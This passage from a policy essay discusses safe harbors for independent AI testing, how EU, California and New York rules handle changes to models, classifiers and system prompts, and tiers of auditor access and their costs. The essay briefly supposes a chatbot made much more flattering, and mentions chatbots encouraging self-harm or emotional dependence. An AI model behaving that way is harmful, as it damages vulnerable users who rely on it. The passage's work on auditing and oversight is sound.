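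For those five, the figure measures legal uncertainty more than an actual ban. An academic who tests refusals is not obviously building a competing product. In the main example of enforcement, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports then listed benchmarking among the concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a nonprofit. The uncertainty may still deter a small group that cannot afford a lawyer.

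Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing in governance, auditing and academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider within a set period and have no commercial purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a safe harbor if auditors follow established good practice. The proposals could conflict because Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to be for-profit companies, which a non-commercial condition might exclude.

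### What the law requires when a model changes

EU and California rules impose duties when a model changes, but their wording applies more clearly to new weights than to a new classifier or system prompt.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that a company must carry out the Code's risk process before releasing a model with systemic risk or "ahead of a significant update of an existing one". Signatories also commit to keeping their model documentation up to date, according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

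The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Retraining a model fits that scope more naturally than changing a filter beside it. But signatories also recognize that it is important to continuously assess whether their safeguards work, so a company that weakened a classifier that its risk assessment relied on would struggle to argue that the assessment still held. A system prompt that changed only the chatbot's tone would probably not count as a significant update. The Commission's guidelines offer little help, because their indicative threshold for a substantial modification is an amount of computation, and editing a system prompt involves no training. Abraham and Bucknall note that such a threshold mainly suits fine-tuning.

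California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, developers must publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of one they already offer. A large enough update to the weights could meet that test. Changing a classifier or system prompt does not clearly meet it, because both are separate from the model.

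Large developers partly set their own threshold for disclosing changes. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website, their published frameworks must cover any criteria that would trigger updates and required disclosures. A tester who suspects an unreported change should therefore check the company's criteria first. If those criteria include changes to safeguards, the tester can hold the company to them.

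New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers would have to file an incident report after changing a classifier or system prompt only if such an incident followed, so these reports would not provide a record of ordinary updates.

The two state laws also leave out some of the harms in the disputes over ChatGPT. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither law covers what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or its encouragement of self-harm, and that the EU Code covers these partially. A change that made a chatbot much more flattering, with serious effects on some users, might therefore fall outside the main concerns of both state laws.

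### Auditors with inside access

Auditors who work inside a company could check facts that it will not publish. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and estimate the cost of each, though they call these estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What auditors could learn about versions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several model versions through the API, with safety classifiers on or off | How the supplied versions behave | $300,000 to $600,000 |
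| 2 | Logs, internal documents, staff interviews, and the ability to remove all safeguards | Whether the audited model matches the deployed one | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access to all models, with monitoring over several years | Whether later changes have made the findings out of date | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving them | Several million dollars a year |

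A level 1 auditor could have resolved much of the dispute over GPT-5 by running the CCDH's prompts on the versions from before and after October 3, with classifiers on and off. But at that level, the auditor largely accepts the company's word that the supplied versions are the ones customers get. At level 2, auditors would check this by developing statistical signatures of the models, and would repeat some of the company's evaluations.

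Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

One proposal addresses "configuration drift", in which an audit treats one test setup as a stand-in for the product without establishing that the two match and will stay matched. An audit certificate would name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it covers, along with the changes that would require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the system again. Automated checks would monitor API behavior and configuration continuously, new releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews, and auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year.

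Inside access can also address the security objection. Auditors can work at the company's offices, on monitored computers, or in isolated digital environments like those companies use to examine each other's records before a merger. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions, though only on small models not in commercial use.

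The public would still have to trust the auditors, who could publish only a summary of what they saw. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that other industries have repeatedly had problems when companies chose their own auditors. They want lead auditors to have no direct stake in the companies they examine, and they call for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on those companies. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, which is another reason to decide early how auditors will be paid.
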